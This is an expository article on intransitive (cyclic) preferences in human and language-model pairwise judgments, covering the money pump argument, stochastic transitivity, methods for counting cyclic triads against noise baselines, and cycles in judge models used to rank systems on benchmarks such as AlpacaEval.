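# Intransitive Preferences in Language Model Judgments and Whether They Can Be Exploited

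## Preferences, cycles and the money pump

A person has intransitive preferences if they pick A over B, B over C, and then C over A. Economists, psychologists and philosophers have debated since the mid-twentieth century whether people really have such preferences and whether having them is a mistake. Large language models also show this pattern when asked to compare options two at a time. Developers use such comparisons to rank texts and train other models, so circular answers are a practical problem. They may also make a model exploitable because, according to the money pump argument, a trader could take all the money of anyone with circular preferences through repeated trades.

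### Preferences that run in a circle

A person comparing two options may strictly prefer one or be indifferent, finding them equally good. Transitivity is the rule that whoever prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. In *What to make of intransitive preferences?*, the philosopher Veit (2024) states the rule in a form that allows for indifference, so that whoever finds A at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, also finds A at least as good as C. A preference cycle, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, breaks the rule. A cycle of strict preferences needs at least three options, and three options compared in all three pairs are called a triad.

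Suppose a shopper is choosing among three second-hand phones. She cares most about battery life, but she knows the advertised figures are rough, so she ignores any difference of two hours or less and takes the phone with the better camera. When the difference is larger, she takes the one with the longer battery life. Phone A runs for 10 hours and has the best camera, phone B runs for 12 hours and has a middling camera, and phone C runs for 14 hours and has the worst camera. She picks A over B and B over C because of their cameras, but she picks C over A because it runs four hours longer. In *Intransitivity of Preferences*, Tversky (1969) described an employer who uses the same rule, hiring the applicant with the higher IQ score unless the scores are within a few points of each other, in which case the employer hires the more experienced one. He thought the rule especially appealing when information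 about the main quality is unreliable.

No ranking fits the shopper's choices, because a ranking has to put some phone first and each of the three loses to another. A utility score fails for the same reason. Such a score attaches a number to each option so that the preferred option always has the higher number, and here A's number would have to exceed B's, B's exceed C's, and C's exceed A's, which makes A's number greater than itself. Tversky points out that the connection runs both ways: for a finite set of options, transitivity is all that a complete set of pairwise preferences needs in order to have such a scale. (A loop made up entirely of indifferences does no harm, since three equal scores describe it.)

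A cycle can also come from applying a clear aim consistently. Butler and Pogrebna (2018), in *Predictably intransitive preferences*, describe a fund manager whose only aim, in any pair of portfolios, is to hold the one likelier to earn more. Portfolio A yields $4 million with probability 2/3 and otherwise $1 million. B yields $3 million for certain. C yields $5 million with probability 1/3 and otherwise $2 million. A beats B and B beats C, each with probability 2/3, yet C beats A with probability 5/9. Given the manager's aim, the cyclic choices are the right ones. Some have objected that the aim is strange, but the arithmetic is not in dispute, because "likelier to earn more" compares two portfolios at a time and such pairwise comparisons can form a cycle.

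### How a language model chooses

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it computes a score for every token that might come next and converts the scores into probabilities. If a prompt describes two options, numbered 1 and 2, and asks for the number of the better one, the model's choice depends on the probabilities of the tokens "1" and "2".

A setting called temperature controls how sharply those probabilities follow the scores. The program divides each score by the temperature T before converting it, so that, when only two tokens are in play,

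probability of "1" = 1 / (1 + e^(−d/T)),

where d is the lead of "1" over "2" in score. With a lead of 0.6, the probability of "1" is about 65% at a temperature of 1 and about 77% at 0.5, and it approaches 100% as the temperature goes to zero. Under sampling, the program draws a token at random according to these probabilities, and the same question can get different answers on different occasions. Under greedy selection it always takes the likeliest token. That makes the answers steadier, but it also hides the margin: a lead of 51 to 49 and a lead of 99 to 1 produce the same output. Many current models write out some reasoning before they answer. Chance variation in the reasoning then shifts the final choice as well, and the simplest way to learn how often the model picks an option is to ask many times.

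A model's context is the text available to it when it answers. Researchers often give each comparison a fresh context, so the model answers "B or C?" with no record of having answered "A or B?". The two answers then share only the model's fixed parameters, the numbers set by training, and no step in the procedure checks one answer against the other. If the comparisons take place in one conversation instead, the context includes the earlier answers, which can influence the later ones.

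Here, a model prefers A to B if it picks A more often than B when asked to choose between them. The word "prefers" describes a pattern in answers and does not imply that the model feels or wants anything.

### Transitivity when choices vary

People do not always answer the same question the same way, and neither do models under sampling. Tversky therefore defined a person as preferring A to B if he chooses A more than half the time. Transitivity can be restated in terms of frequencies in two common ways. Weak stochastic transitivity requires that if A beats B at least half the time, and B beats C at least half the time, then A beats C at least half the time. Strong stochastic transitivity requires that, under the same conditions, A beats C at least as often as the larger of the other two win rates. If A beats B in 70% of trials and B beats C in 80%, a 60% win rate for A over C satisfies the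 weak condition but violates the strong one, which requires at least 80%.

Single answers can form a cycle when the win rates behind them are transitive. Win rates of 60% for A over B, 60% for B over C and 70% for A over C satisfy even the strong condition, but someone who collects one answer per pair will see a cycle 22% of the time by chance.

A stricter description still is the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each option one score s and derives the chance of winning from the difference between two scores:

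probability that A beats B = 1 / (1 + e^(−(s_A − s_B))).

In a Bradley–Terry model, odds multiply along a chain. If A beats B at odds of 2 to 1, and B beats C at 3 to 1, then A beats C at 6 to 1, or about 86% of the time. The model therefore always satisfies strong stochastic transitivity and cannot represent a cycle. Suppose instead that A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each in two thirds of an equal number of trials. The best-fitting scores are all equal, so anyone who looks only at the scores will see a three-way tie.

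The same formula governs the choice between two tokens at a temperature of 1, but this similarity can mislead. A language model computes the scores of "1" and "2" afresh from the whole prompt, which contains both options. The difference between the two token scores therefore need not equal a difference between two fixed scores, one for each option, so the model's design doesn't rule out cycles.

### The money pump

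Suppose the shopper now owns phone A. A trader offers her phone C in exchange for A and one dollar. She prefers C to A, and she accepts if the difference is worth more than a dollar to her. The trader then offers B for C and a dollar, and then A for B and a dollar, and she accepts each time for the same reason. She now has phone A again, but three dollars less. The trader has his original stock back and can repeat the trades. A shopper with transitive preferences can't be exploited this way, because every swap she pays for moves her up her own ranking and she soon reaches the top.

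Donald Davidson, J. C. C. McKinsey and Patrick Suppes published the money pump argument in 1955. Their victim is a scholar choosing among three university posts in which the salary rises as the rank falls, and a department head charges him for each move. They used the story to defend transitivity as a condition of rational preference. Frank Ramsey had made a related point about belief in a 1926 essay. Someone who gives rain and no rain a 60% chance each should be willing to pay 60 cents for a bet that returns a dollar if it rains, and another 60 cents for a bet that returns a dollar if it does not. She pays $1.20 and collects $1 whatever the weather. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book. In both arguments, an inconsistency leads to a certain loss, but the money pump works only if the victim accepts each offer without looking ahead, the goods can change hands, and making offers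 costs the trader nothing.

### Cycles in human choices

Researchers asked whether people have cyclic preferences before they asked the same of models, and both questions are hard to answer for much the same reason. Tversky tried to produce cycles with five gambles, each of which paid a sum of money if a spinner stopped on the black part of a disc. From the first gamble to the fifth, the payoff fell from $5.00 to $4.00 while the chance of winning rose from 7 in 24 to 11 in 24. Participants saw the payoffs as figures but the chances only as areas on the disc, so a small difference in chance was easy to disregard. Tversky predicted that some people would choose by payoff when comparing neighbouring gambles and by chance of winning when comparing gambles far apart.

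Tversky screened 18 Harvard undergraduates and kept the eight whose answers leaned this way, then showed them each pair 20 times over five weekly sessions. Six of the eight violated weak stochastic transitivity, all in the predicted direction, and the violation was significant for five of them by his statistical test. One student chose each gamble over the next in line between 75% and 85% of the time, but chose the last over the first 85% of the time. When Tversky explained transitivity to the participants afterwards, they were almost certain that their own preferences obeyed it. Among 36 other students, 13 showed the pattern with the original gambles, but only six did when he widened the gaps in probability.

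The dispute since then has been about noise. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, recount that Geoffrey Iverson and Jean-Claude Falmagne reanalysed the data in 1985 with a more suitable statistical test and found only one significant violation. Regenwetter and colleagues also raise the more basic objection that a person's majority choices can form a cycle even if she follows a transitive ranking every time she chooses. Suppose a student repeatedly offers a professor two possible meeting places, and she always picks the nearer one. She teaches in a different building on each of three days, so her ranking of the places by distance can change from day to day. Over a term she may choose A over B, B over C and C over A, each two thirds of the time, although her ranking on any given day is transitive.

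Regenwetter and colleagues therefore prefer another test, the triangle inequality, which requires that the rate of choosing A over B, plus the rate of choosing B over C, minus the rate of choosing A over C, not exceed 1. Any mixture of transitive rankings satisfies it. The professor passes, with a total of exactly 1. Someone who chooses A over B 90% of the time, B over C 90% of the time and A over C only 70% of the time fails, with a total of 1.1, despite satisfying weak stochastic transitivity. One of Tversky's eight participants significantly violated the inequality. In a repetition with 18 students and no screening, one student did so, in two of three sets of gambles. But Butler and Pogrebna note that cyclic preferences can pass the test, and a person with one fixed ranking can fail it by making more mistakes on one pair than on the others.

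Butler and Pogrebna also found the most striking raw rates of cyclic choice. They gave 100 University of Warwick students choices between lotteries modelled on the fund manager's portfolios. In one triad the options were £10 for certain, a two-thirds chance of £15 with £3 otherwise, and a one-third chance of £27 with £5 otherwise. About 60% of the students gave cyclic answers, and 26% gave the same cycle both times they saw the triad. If each answer came from a transitive ranking drawn at random, cycles could make up at most 8/27 of the patterns, or about 30%. This triad was the most extreme of the 11 tested, and most of the others stayed below 30%.

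*Identifying Nontransitive Preferences* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani, 2023) adds a second kind of evidence, the time people take to choose. People decide more slowly, and make more errors, when two options are close in value to them, so if cycles were mostly noise, they should contain slow choices. The paper's test counts a preference for A over B as established only if, for any deadline, the choices made before it include at least as many of A as of B. The paper applies this test to two existing datasets on lottery choices, with 60 and 30 participants. Among the loops of options in which the test established every preference, the preferences formed a cycle in 19% of loops in the first dataset and 14% in the second.

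Those percentages are shares of only the loops that the test could settle, which were 21% of all loops in the first dataset and 54% in the second. Of the violations of weak stochastic transitivity that people committed, the test confirmed 19% and 40% as genuine and left the rest unresolved. In their revision of the paper, Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani (2024) compare two participants. One made the choices in his cycle at rates of 55%, 80% and 60%, and the other at 65%, 90% and 60%. Although these rates are similar, response times confirm only the second participant's cycle. They regard the matter as settled. That seems fair if one accepts their assumptions that stronger preferences make for faster choices and that errors average out to zero, and it is enough to reject the view that human cycles are all noise.

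Response times are less useful for a language model, which does the same amount of computation for each token however close the options are. But a researcher with access to the token probabilities can use them to calculate the margin of a direct answer, which was impossible with Tversky's students.

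## How answers are turned into preferences and cycles are counted

Researchers look for cycles by asking a model to compare pairs of options, reducing its answers to a win rate or a verdict for each pair, and counting the triads whose verdicts form a cycle, such as A over B, B over C and C over A. Each step can create or hide cycles, so a cycle rate is hard to interpret without knowing how it was measured.

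### Collecting the answers

The researcher first needs a list of options. For *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika, Yin and colleagues assembled 500 short descriptions of events, such as receiving a kayak or the United States adopting a national carbon tax. For *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026), Chawla, Thompson and Young used four lists of 50 options: jokes, people a runaway car might kill, US cities to compare by population, and isotopes to compare by half-life. A list of n options contains n(n−1)/2 pairs and n(n−1)(n−2)/6 triads, so 50 options make 1,225 pairs and 19,600 triads.

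Mazeika and colleagues had 500 options, which make 124,750 pairs. They compared only some of these, favouring pairs whose options looked close in value based on the answers so far. Close pairs produce more accidental cycles, so the selection of options and pairs affects the cycle rate. Chawla and colleagues instead avoided close values when choosing cities, skipping any city whose population was within 3,000 of that of the last city they had chosen.

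The prompt then forces a choice. Mazeika and colleagues label the options A and B, ask which state of the world the model would prefer, and tell it to respond with only "A" or "B". Without that instruction, a model might answer that both are fine, leaving no preference to record. But the instruction also makes an indifferent model pick one. Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober (2025), in *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom*, limited the answer to a single token because some of their models had not been trained as chat assistants and otherwise produced unusable text. This limit also stops a model from reasoning before it answers.

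Researchers then repeat each question while changing details that should not affect the answer. Chawla and colleagues wrote four versions of the instructions for each list. For the jokes, they phrased the request in two ways, each with and without telling the model that it was a comedian. They showed each pair in both orders under each version, making eight conditions, and sampled several answers in each. Song and colleagues collected 60,000 answers from ten of Meta's Llama models by presenting pairs of gambles in both orders, in six formats and with ten random seeds. The formats gave the chance of winning as a fraction or a percentage and wrote the prize in three ways.

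Song and colleagues analysed each format separately, with 20 answers per pair. Chawla and colleagues pooled all eight conditions in their main analysis. Pooling gives more answers per pair, but it could make a model look cyclic when it followed a different transitive ranking under each wording.

The number of samples researchers need depends on how much of the model they can inspect. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, read token scores directly from models with public parameters, so a single pass gave them the choice probability with no sampling error. For proprietary models they had to sample. Mazeika and colleagues usually sampled each prompt ten times at a temperature of 1. Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury (2026), in *LFQA-HP-1M*, had judge models compare long answers to questions three times at a temperature of 0 and took the majority. At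 that temperature the three runs are nearly identical, so their agreement is little evidence of how strongly the judge prefers one answer.

### Position, wording and labels

Position bias can produce almost any cycle rate, depending on the order in which options are shown. Suppose a model always picks the first option. If the researcher shows A before B, B before C and A before C, the model picks A, B and A, and these preferences are transitive. If the researcher instead shows C before A in the last pair, the model picks A, B and C, which form a cycle. If the researcher randomizes the order within each pair, the model's choices among the options are as random as coin flips. If the researcher shows every pair in both orders and averages the results, every win rate is 50%.

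A milder bias toward the first option can also produce a cycle in the win rates, even when the model's underlying scores are transitive. Suppose a model follows the Bradley–Terry formula with scores of 0 for A, 0.7 for B and 1.4 for C, and that whichever option comes first gets an extra point. If the researcher always shows the pairs in alphabetical order, A beats B in 57% of trials, B beats C in 57%, and C beats A in 60%.

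Averaging over both orders repairs this. If an option leads by d in score and the first position adds b, its average win rate is

½ [ 1 / (1 + e^(−(d+b))) + 1 / (1 + e^(−(d−b))) ],

which exceeds one half exactly when d is positive, whatever the size of b. The average therefore identifies the preferred option in each pair, but it can misstate the strength of the preference. With scores of 2, 1 and 0 and no position bias, A beats B in 73% of trials and B beats C in 73%. If the comparison of A with C has a strong position bias, with b equal to 4, A's average win rate over C is only 56%, although the Bradley–Terry formula without the bias would give 88%.

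Mazeika and colleagues interpret order-dependent answers as indifference. When they offered OpenAI's GPT-4o a choice between $3,000 and a car, it answered "A" in both orders. It chose the money in both orders when they raised the sum to $10,000, and the car in both orders when they lowered it to $1,000. Across many models, utility scores fitted to answers averaged over both orders also predicted unseen choices better than scores fitted to unaveraged answers. These results are good evidence that position matters most when the options are close in value. But an average of 50% can mean either that the model answers at random or that it always follows position, and the two can be distinguished only by looking at the results for each order separately.

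Models can also be biased towards a particular label, so Chawla and colleagues replaced "A" and "B" with random letters. However, their algorithm, as they describe it, draws the letters once for each pair and keeps them through all eight conditions. A bias towards one letter would then shift that pair's win rate, and further sampling would not remove the shift. Because the shift would differ from pair to pair, it could be mistaken for intransitivity. Drawing new letters for every question would avoid the problem.

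Mazeika and colleagues recomputed the scores of GPT-4o and a smaller version of it under different labels, phrasings and languages, and the scores correlated strongly. This suggests that the broad ranking doesn't depend much on these choices. It is weaker evidence about cycles, which mostly involve options close in value, because two sets of scores can correlate strongly and still rank many close pairs differently.

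### Refusals and ties

A model may also refuse to choose, or reply with something other than a label. Chawla and colleagues discard such replies, so a model that answers only 10 of 100 questions about a pair and picks A in eight of them gives A a win rate of 80%, the same as a model that picks A in 80 of 100. Reading token probabilities has the same problem. If "A" has a probability of 30%, "B" has 10% and other tokens share the rest, rescaling the two to add up to 100% gives A a win rate of 75%. Buchanan and Foster separately report the total probability of the offered labels, which shows how much the rescaling left out. When a pair has no valid answers, every triad containing it drops out of the count. In a list of 50 options, each such pair removes 48 triads.

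Chawla and colleagues report that some models write that they are picking at random when a dilemma is hard. Random picks move a win rate towards 50% without changing which option is ahead. If a model picks at random between A and B in 40% of trials and picks A in 90% of the others, A's win rate is 74%. The researcher therefore needs more samples to identify the favourite.

Ties also complicate the count. Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, averaged the judge model's probabilities over both orders and counted anything from 47.5% to 52.5% as a tie. Each comparison in a triad can then be a win, a tie or a loss, which makes 27 possible patterns. They class 14 of these as non-transitive, but only two of the 14 are cycles of strict preferences. The other 12 violate a wider form of transitivity that also covers indifference. In one of them, A ties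 with B and B ties with C, but A beats C.

Even a perfect Bradley–Terry chooser can produce that pattern. If A beats B 52% of the time and B beats C 52% of the time, A beats C 54% of the time, and Xu and colleagues would record two ties and a win. In their tests, when OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo judged the outputs of three similar models, 20.87% of triads were non-transitive with the tie band and 1.99% without it, on the same answers. This judge mostly chose by position, so its averaged preferences were close to 50%. Xu and colleagues suggest that without the band, other fixed biases decided the verdicts transitively. Neither figure is a good estimate of how often the judge's preferences about quality are cyclic.

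### Counting cyclic triads

Once every pair has a strict verdict, counting is simple. Maurice Kendall and Bernard Babington Smith published the formula in 1940. If there are n options and each option wins s of its comparisons, then

cyclic triads = n(n−1)(n−2)/6 − the sum of s(s−1)/2 over all options.

The formula works because a transitive triad has exactly one option that beats the other two, and a cyclic triad has none. An option with s wins beats both members of s(s−1)/2 pairs, so summing this over all options counts the transitive triads. Subtracting that sum from the total number of triads gives the number of cyclic ones.

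For example, five options with win counts of 3, 2, 2, 2 and 1 form 5 × 4 × 3 / 6 = 10 triads. The option with three wins accounts for three transitive triads, each option with two wins accounts for one, and the option with one win accounts for none. Six triads are therefore transitive, and the other four are cyclic.

Counting triads is also enough to detect longer cycles. Suppose A beats B, B beats C, C beats D, and D beats A. If C beats A, then A, B and C form a cycle. If A beats C, then A, C and D form one. Either way, three of the four items form a cycle, and the same argument applies to cycles of any greater length.

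The formula requires a strict verdict for every pair. Counting a tie as half a win for each option can make the formula report cycles that don't exist. For example, if a model is indifferent among five options, each option gets two wins from its four ties, and the formula gives five cyclic triads, the most that five options can have.

The natural baseline is a judge that decides every pair by flipping a coin. The three comparisons in a triad have eight possible outcomes, two of which are cycles, so random verdicts make a quarter of triads cyclic on average. With five options, that is 2.5 of the ten triads. Four cyclic triads is worse than the chance average, but not convincingly. Of the 1,024 possible sets of verdicts on five options, 304 contain four or more cyclic triads, so random verdicts produce at least four about 30% of the time. Another 120 sets contain none, so random verdicts look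 perfectly transitive about 12% of the time.

Excluding some triads changes how often random answers produce a cycle. Buchanan and Foster score a triad only if its first two answers form a chain, such as A over B and B over C. Four of the eight possible outcomes begin with a chain and two of those are cycles, so random answers produce a cycle in half of the scored triads. Jahan and colleagues exclude a triad as untestable if B beats both A and C, because the remaining comparison cannot complete a cycle. If they exclude nothing else, six outcomes remain and two are cycles, so random answers produce a cycle a third of the time.

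### Cycles produced by noise

A fairer comparison is with a chooser that has transitive preferences but sometimes departs from them. Suppose a Bradley–Terry chooser prefers A to B at odds of 4 to 1 and B to C at 4 to 1. It then prefers A to C at 16 to 1. The corresponding win rates are 80%, 80% and about 94%. Asked once about each pair, it can form a cycle in two ways:

- A over B, B over C, C over A: 0.8 × 0.8 × 1/17 = 3.8%
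- B over A, C over B, A over C: 0.2 × 0.2 × 16/17 = 3.8%

Together these make up 7.5% of triads. None of these cycles reflects a cyclic preference.

Asking each question repeatedly removes nearly all false cycles. If the researcher asks about each pair nine times and takes the majority answer, that answer is wrong 2% of the time when the model expresses the preference in 80% of its answers, and less than once in 10,000 times when it does so in 94%. The rate of false cycles falls to about 0.05%.

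Repeating each question helps much less when the options are close. If A beats B 55% of the time and B beats C 55% of the time, a Bradley–Terry chooser produces cycles in 24% of triads when asked about each pair once, and in 21% when asked about each pair nine times and the majority answer is taken. Both figures are close to the 25% expected from coin flips.

The calculation also assumes that samples are independent, and nine runs at a temperature of 0 are not. Even at higher temperatures, repeating a single prompt shows only the model's usual answer to that prompt, which may change if the prompt is reworded.

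Any Bradley–Terry chooser is equally likely to cycle in either direction, as in the earlier example, because the odds around the loop multiply to one. If a triad cycles much more often in one direction than in the other, noise around a single set of Bradley–Terry scores cannot explain the difference.

### Measuring the degree of intransitivity

Like greedy selection, a majority verdict discards the margin, so a loop of 51% win rates counts the same as a loop of 99% ones. One alternative is to weight cycles by their probability:

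cycle probability = p(A over B) × p(B over C) × p(C over A) + p(B over A) × p(C over B) × p(A over C).

This is the chance that single answers to the three questions form a cycle. It is 25% for the 51% loop and 97% for the 99% loop. But it is also 7.5% for the transitive chooser at odds of 4 to 1, so a positive value does not prove that a preference is cyclic. Mazeika and colleagues report the probability of a cycle in randomly sampled triads, but the appendix they cite for the method gives no formula, so it is unclear whether they weighted cycles in this way or counted cycles in the majority verdicts.

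Xu and colleagues also measure departures from the Bradley–Terry model. For each pair in a triad, they use the model to predict the win rate from the rates of the other two pairs. If A beats B 70% of the time and B beats C 80% of the time, for example, the model predicts that A beats C about 90% of the time. They calculate the divergence between the predicted and observed rates and average it over the three pairs. This average is above zero whenever the predicted and observed rates differ, even if the triad contains no cycle.

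Chawla and colleagues measure departures from strong stochastic transitivity. They first calculate each option's Borda count, its average win rate against all the others, and arrange every triad so that A has the highest count and C the lowest. The deficit of a triad is the amount by which A's win rate over C falls short of the larger of the other two rates:

deficit = max( max(p(A over B), p(B over C)) − p(A over C), 0 ).

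They average this over all triads. For the earlier triad with win rates of 70%, 80% and 60%, the deficit is 0.20.

That triad has a large deficit but no cycle. Conversely, rates of 53% for A over B, 53% for B over C and 51% for C over A form a cycle with a deficit of only 0.04. If B's rate over C falls to 51%, the cycle remains, but the deficit can drop to zero because, if these are the only three options, the Borda counts now rank C above B. A large average deficit is therefore evidence against one kind of model of the answers, but it does not measure how many cycles there are.

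Even a transitive chooser will show some deficit in a finite sample, so Chawla and colleagues estimate how much to expect from noise. They fit a rising curve that converts the gap between two options' Borda counts into a win rate. They use this curve to simulate 1,000 datasets, each with as many answers per pair as the real one, and calculate each one's average deficit. If hardly any simulated deficits are as large as the observed one, sampling noise around a single ordering is an unlikely explanation. The method uses the Borda gap to approximate the gap between underlying scores, which they justify for scores that are close together.

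They repeated the test within each combination of wording and order and found an excess deficit every time. Because each test uses a single wording, a mixture of wordings cannot explain the result. A constant position bias still could, because it can create cycles when the order is fixed, as in the alphabetical example. In their pooled analysis, a constant position bias cannot explain the result, but differences between wordings could. Averaging the two orders within each wording would rule out both explanations.

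In a random utility model, the value of each option varies from one choice to the next, and the chooser takes whichever option has the higher value at the time. Chawla and colleagues state that all such models satisfy strong stochastic transitivity, but their definition includes only models with independent and identically distributed noise. In those models, the win rate depends only on the gap between two options' average values. If A has a higher average than B, and B has a higher average than C, the gap between A and C is at least as large as either of the other two gaps, so A beats C at least as often as A beats B or B beats C. Random utility models with other kinds of noise may not satisfy strong stochastic transitivity.

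Suppose the values of A, B and C follow independent normal distributions with means of 2, 1 and 0 and standard deviations of 0.5, 0.5 and 3. A then beats B 92% of the time, B beats C 63% of the time, and A beats C 74% of the time. The majority choices follow the order of the means, so they are transitive, but the strong-transitivity deficit is 0.18 because C's value varies so widely that it often beats A by chance. Mazeika and colleagues fit a model of this type, with a separate variance for each option, so a violation of strong transitivity is not evidence against their model. If the values of different options vary together, even weak stochastic transitivity can fail, as it does for the professor.

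Buchanan and Foster prove that sampling a token is equivalent to adding independent, identically distributed shocks to the token scores and choosing the token with the highest total. Their result covers only the tokens within one prompt, so it does not guarantee strong stochastic transitivity across prompts.

Song and colleagues instead use Bayesian model comparison, which relies on Bayes factors. A Bayes factor is the probability of the observed answers under one model divided by their probability under another. They test two transitive models, weak stochastic transitivity and a random mixture of transitive rankings, each against a model that allows any win rates. A Bayes factor above 3.16 counts as substantial evidence for the transitive model, one below 0.316 as substantial evidence against it, and anything in between as inconclusive. The two transitive models need separate tests because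 neither implies the other.

Unlike a significance test, this method can produce evidence for transitivity, but that evidence is weak when there are few options. If all win rates are equally likely beforehand, three quarters of the possibilities for a single triad satisfy weak stochastic transitivity, so the ratio cannot exceed 4/3, however consistent the answers are. With five options, only 120 of the 1,024 sets of verdicts are transitive, and the maximum rises to about 8.5. Under the same assumption, if a model always picked the option listed first, each option would win exactly half the trials in every pair, and the ratio would be 1.

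### Comparing published rates

The measures suit different questions, and the coin-flipper's result on each shows how far apart they are.

| Measure | Use | Long-run result for a coin-flipper |
|---|---|---|
| Cyclic share of triads, one answer per pair | Predicting how often single answers will conflict | 25% |
| Cyclic share of triads, majority of an odd number of answers | Checking whether the usual choices fit one ranking | 25% |
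| Cyclic share of triads that begin with a chain | The same check, leaving out triads that cannot cycle | 50% |
| Average strong-transitivity deficit | Checking whether strengths of preference fit one scale with equal noise | 0 |
| Bayes factor for weak stochastic transitivity | Weighing transitive win rates against unrestricted ones | 1 on average |

The zero is correct because, with enough samples, all of a coin-flipper's win rates settle at 50%, and equal win rates satisfy strong stochastic transitivity.

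The same chooser can therefore have several cycle rates. The chooser with odds of 4 to 1, 4 to 1 and 16 to 1 has a rate of 7.5% if a researcher asks once about each pair, and 0.05% if the researcher asks nine times and takes the majority answer. The rate is 11% if the researcher asks once and counts only triads in which the answers about A and B and about B and C place B in the middle. Studies also differ in how close their options are and in how they treat ties, refusals and the order of options, so a rate of 5% in one study and 15% in another may reflect the same behaviour.

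A published violation rate is easier to interpret alongside the rate that a transitive chooser with similar win rates would produce under the same procedure, as in the simulations by Chawla and colleagues. Jahan and colleagues report violation rates for three judge models without this baseline, so an unknown share of the violations could be due to noise. Comparing models within one study is safer because the options and procedure are the same, but a model whose win rates are closer to 50% will still produce more cycles by chance.

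## Cycles when models judge the quality of texts

A judge model reads an instruction and two responses from different language models, then picks the better one. Developers use these verdicts to rank the models on open-ended tasks, which have no answer key, because human raters are expensive. If the verdicts cycle, the ranking may depend on which models the developer chose to compare with each other.

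### What a single baseline assumes

Comparing every pair among 20 systems takes 190 comparisons per instruction. AlpacaEval, a widely used automatic benchmark, makes far fewer because it compares each system only with a fixed baseline, OpenAI's GPT-4-Turbo. It ranks systems by their win rate against the baseline over 805 instructions. It can therefore place one system above another without the judge ever comparing the two.

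Inferring which of two systems would beat the other from their win rates against a shared baseline relies on transitivity, and often on a stronger form than weak stochastic transitivity. If system X beats the baseline 60% of the time and system Y beats it 40% of the time, weak stochastic transitivity is enough to conclude that X beats Y at least half the time. But if X's win rate is 30% and Y's is 25%, both lose to the baseline, and weak stochastic transitivity allows either one to beat the other.

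Strong stochastic transitivity is enough to show that Y cannot be better than X. If Y beat X more than half the time, the baseline would have to beat X at least as often as it beats Y, which is 75% of the time. It beats X only 70% of the time. AlpacaEval often needs this stronger assumption because many systems lose to GPT-4-Turbo. Of the six systems that Xu and colleagues studied most closely, only GPT-4o beat it, with a win rate of 51.3%.

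### Verdicts on close and distant systems

Xu and colleagues took the published responses of 20 systems that appear on both AlpacaEval and Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between two models' responses. They used GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo as judges, at a temperature of 0. For each comparison, they called the judge four times, twice with the responses in each order, and averaged the probabilities.

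They then chose four trios of systems based on how close their AlpacaEval win rates were. The most widely spaced trio was GPT-4o at 51.3%, Qwen1.5-72B at 26.5% and Mistral-7B at 14.7%. The most closely spaced was Qwen1.5-72B, Claude 3 Sonnet at 25.6% and an early GPT-4 at 22.1%. The other two trios each had one close pair and one distant pair. Each trio provides 805 triads of responses, one for each instruction.

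With near-even verdicts counted as ties, GPT-4-Turbo violated transitivity in 3.98% of triads for the widely spaced trio, 3.98% and 5.96% for the trios in between, and 8.45% for the closest trio. Without this tie rule, practically every violation is a strict cycle, and the rates ranged from 0.25% for the widely spaced trio to 2.86% (23 of 805 triads) for the closest.

GPT-3.5-Turbo showed no such pattern. Its rate stayed between 20.9% and 22.9% with the tie band, however close the systems were, and between 0.25% and 1.99% without it. It seldom formed strict cycles, but its win rates fitted a single scale much worse than GPT-4-Turbo's. Its average divergence from the Bradley–Terry model's predictions was about 0.26 for all four trios, while GPT-4-Turbo's rose from 0.112 for the widely spaced trio to 0.143 for the closest.

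Xu and colleagues also computed both measures for every trio among the 20 systems, with GPT-4-Turbo as judge, because four hand-picked trios are weak evidence for a claim about closeness. Both measures peaked where the systems' win rates were closest.

In the conference version, Xu and colleagues added GPT-4o-mini as a judge, and it violated transitivity in 3.4% to 4.0% of AlpacaEval triads. They repeated the test on 200 prompts from Arena-Hard-Auto, a set of demanding user requests. GPT-3.5-Turbo's violation rates there were 17% to 28%, while those of GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-4o-mini were 1% to 5.5%. One percentage point is only two prompts, so this test is too small to show which of the latter two judges violates transitivity less often.

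### Rankings that change with the baseline

Cycles among responses need not produce cycles among systems. When Xu and colleagues averaged GPT-4-Turbo's verdicts over all instructions, they found no cycle in the 1,140 possible triads of 20 systems. When they kept only one randomly chosen call for each comparison, they found one cycle, in which Qwen1.5-72B beat Yi-34B, Yi-34B beat Claude 3 Opus, and Claude 3 Opus beat Qwen1.5-72B.

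The rankings still depended on the baseline. Xu and colleagues used each of the 20 systems as the baseline in turn and obtained 20 rankings. Only 20% of the systems held the same place in all of them, and two rankings gave the same place to 61% of the systems on average. For example, GPT-4-Turbo ranked above GPT-4o when the baseline was Claude 3 Opus (win rates of 72% and 68%) but below it when the baseline was Llama-3-70B (67% and 68%). An organiser can therefore influence the result by choosing the baseline, and Xu and colleagues recommend tournaments among all systems instead.

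This is a serious defect in the benchmark but weak evidence about the judge. Part of the instability is ordinary sampling error. With 805 instructions, a win rate near 70% has a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, which is more than the gap between 67% and 68%.

Averaging over instructions can also make the order of two systems depend on the baseline, even when the judge is transitive on each instruction. Suppose a judge ranks the responses of four systems X, P, Y, Q from best to worst on one instruction and Y, Q, X, P on another. With P as the baseline, X wins twice and Y once. With Q as the baseline, Y wins twice and X once. The order reverses because the systems have different strengths, not because the judge made a cyclic choice. Only comparisons among three responses to the same instruction show whether the judge itself cycles.

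### Other tests of judges

Jahan and colleagues looked for cycles among long answers to questions, most of them from Reddit and Stack Exchange. They found violation rates of 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Meta's Llama-4-Scout and 15.3% for Google's Gemini-2.5-flash. Under their counting rule, random verdicts would produce a rate of 33%.

Their rates need converting before they can stand beside rates for all triads. If the labels A, B and C have nothing to do with quality, B is the best answer in a third of the transitive triads, which makes those triads untestable. A rate of v among the tested triads then corresponds to

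2v / (3 − v)

among all triads. That gives about 3.2% for GPT-4o, 8.5% for Llama and 10.7% for Gemini, against 25% for random verdicts.

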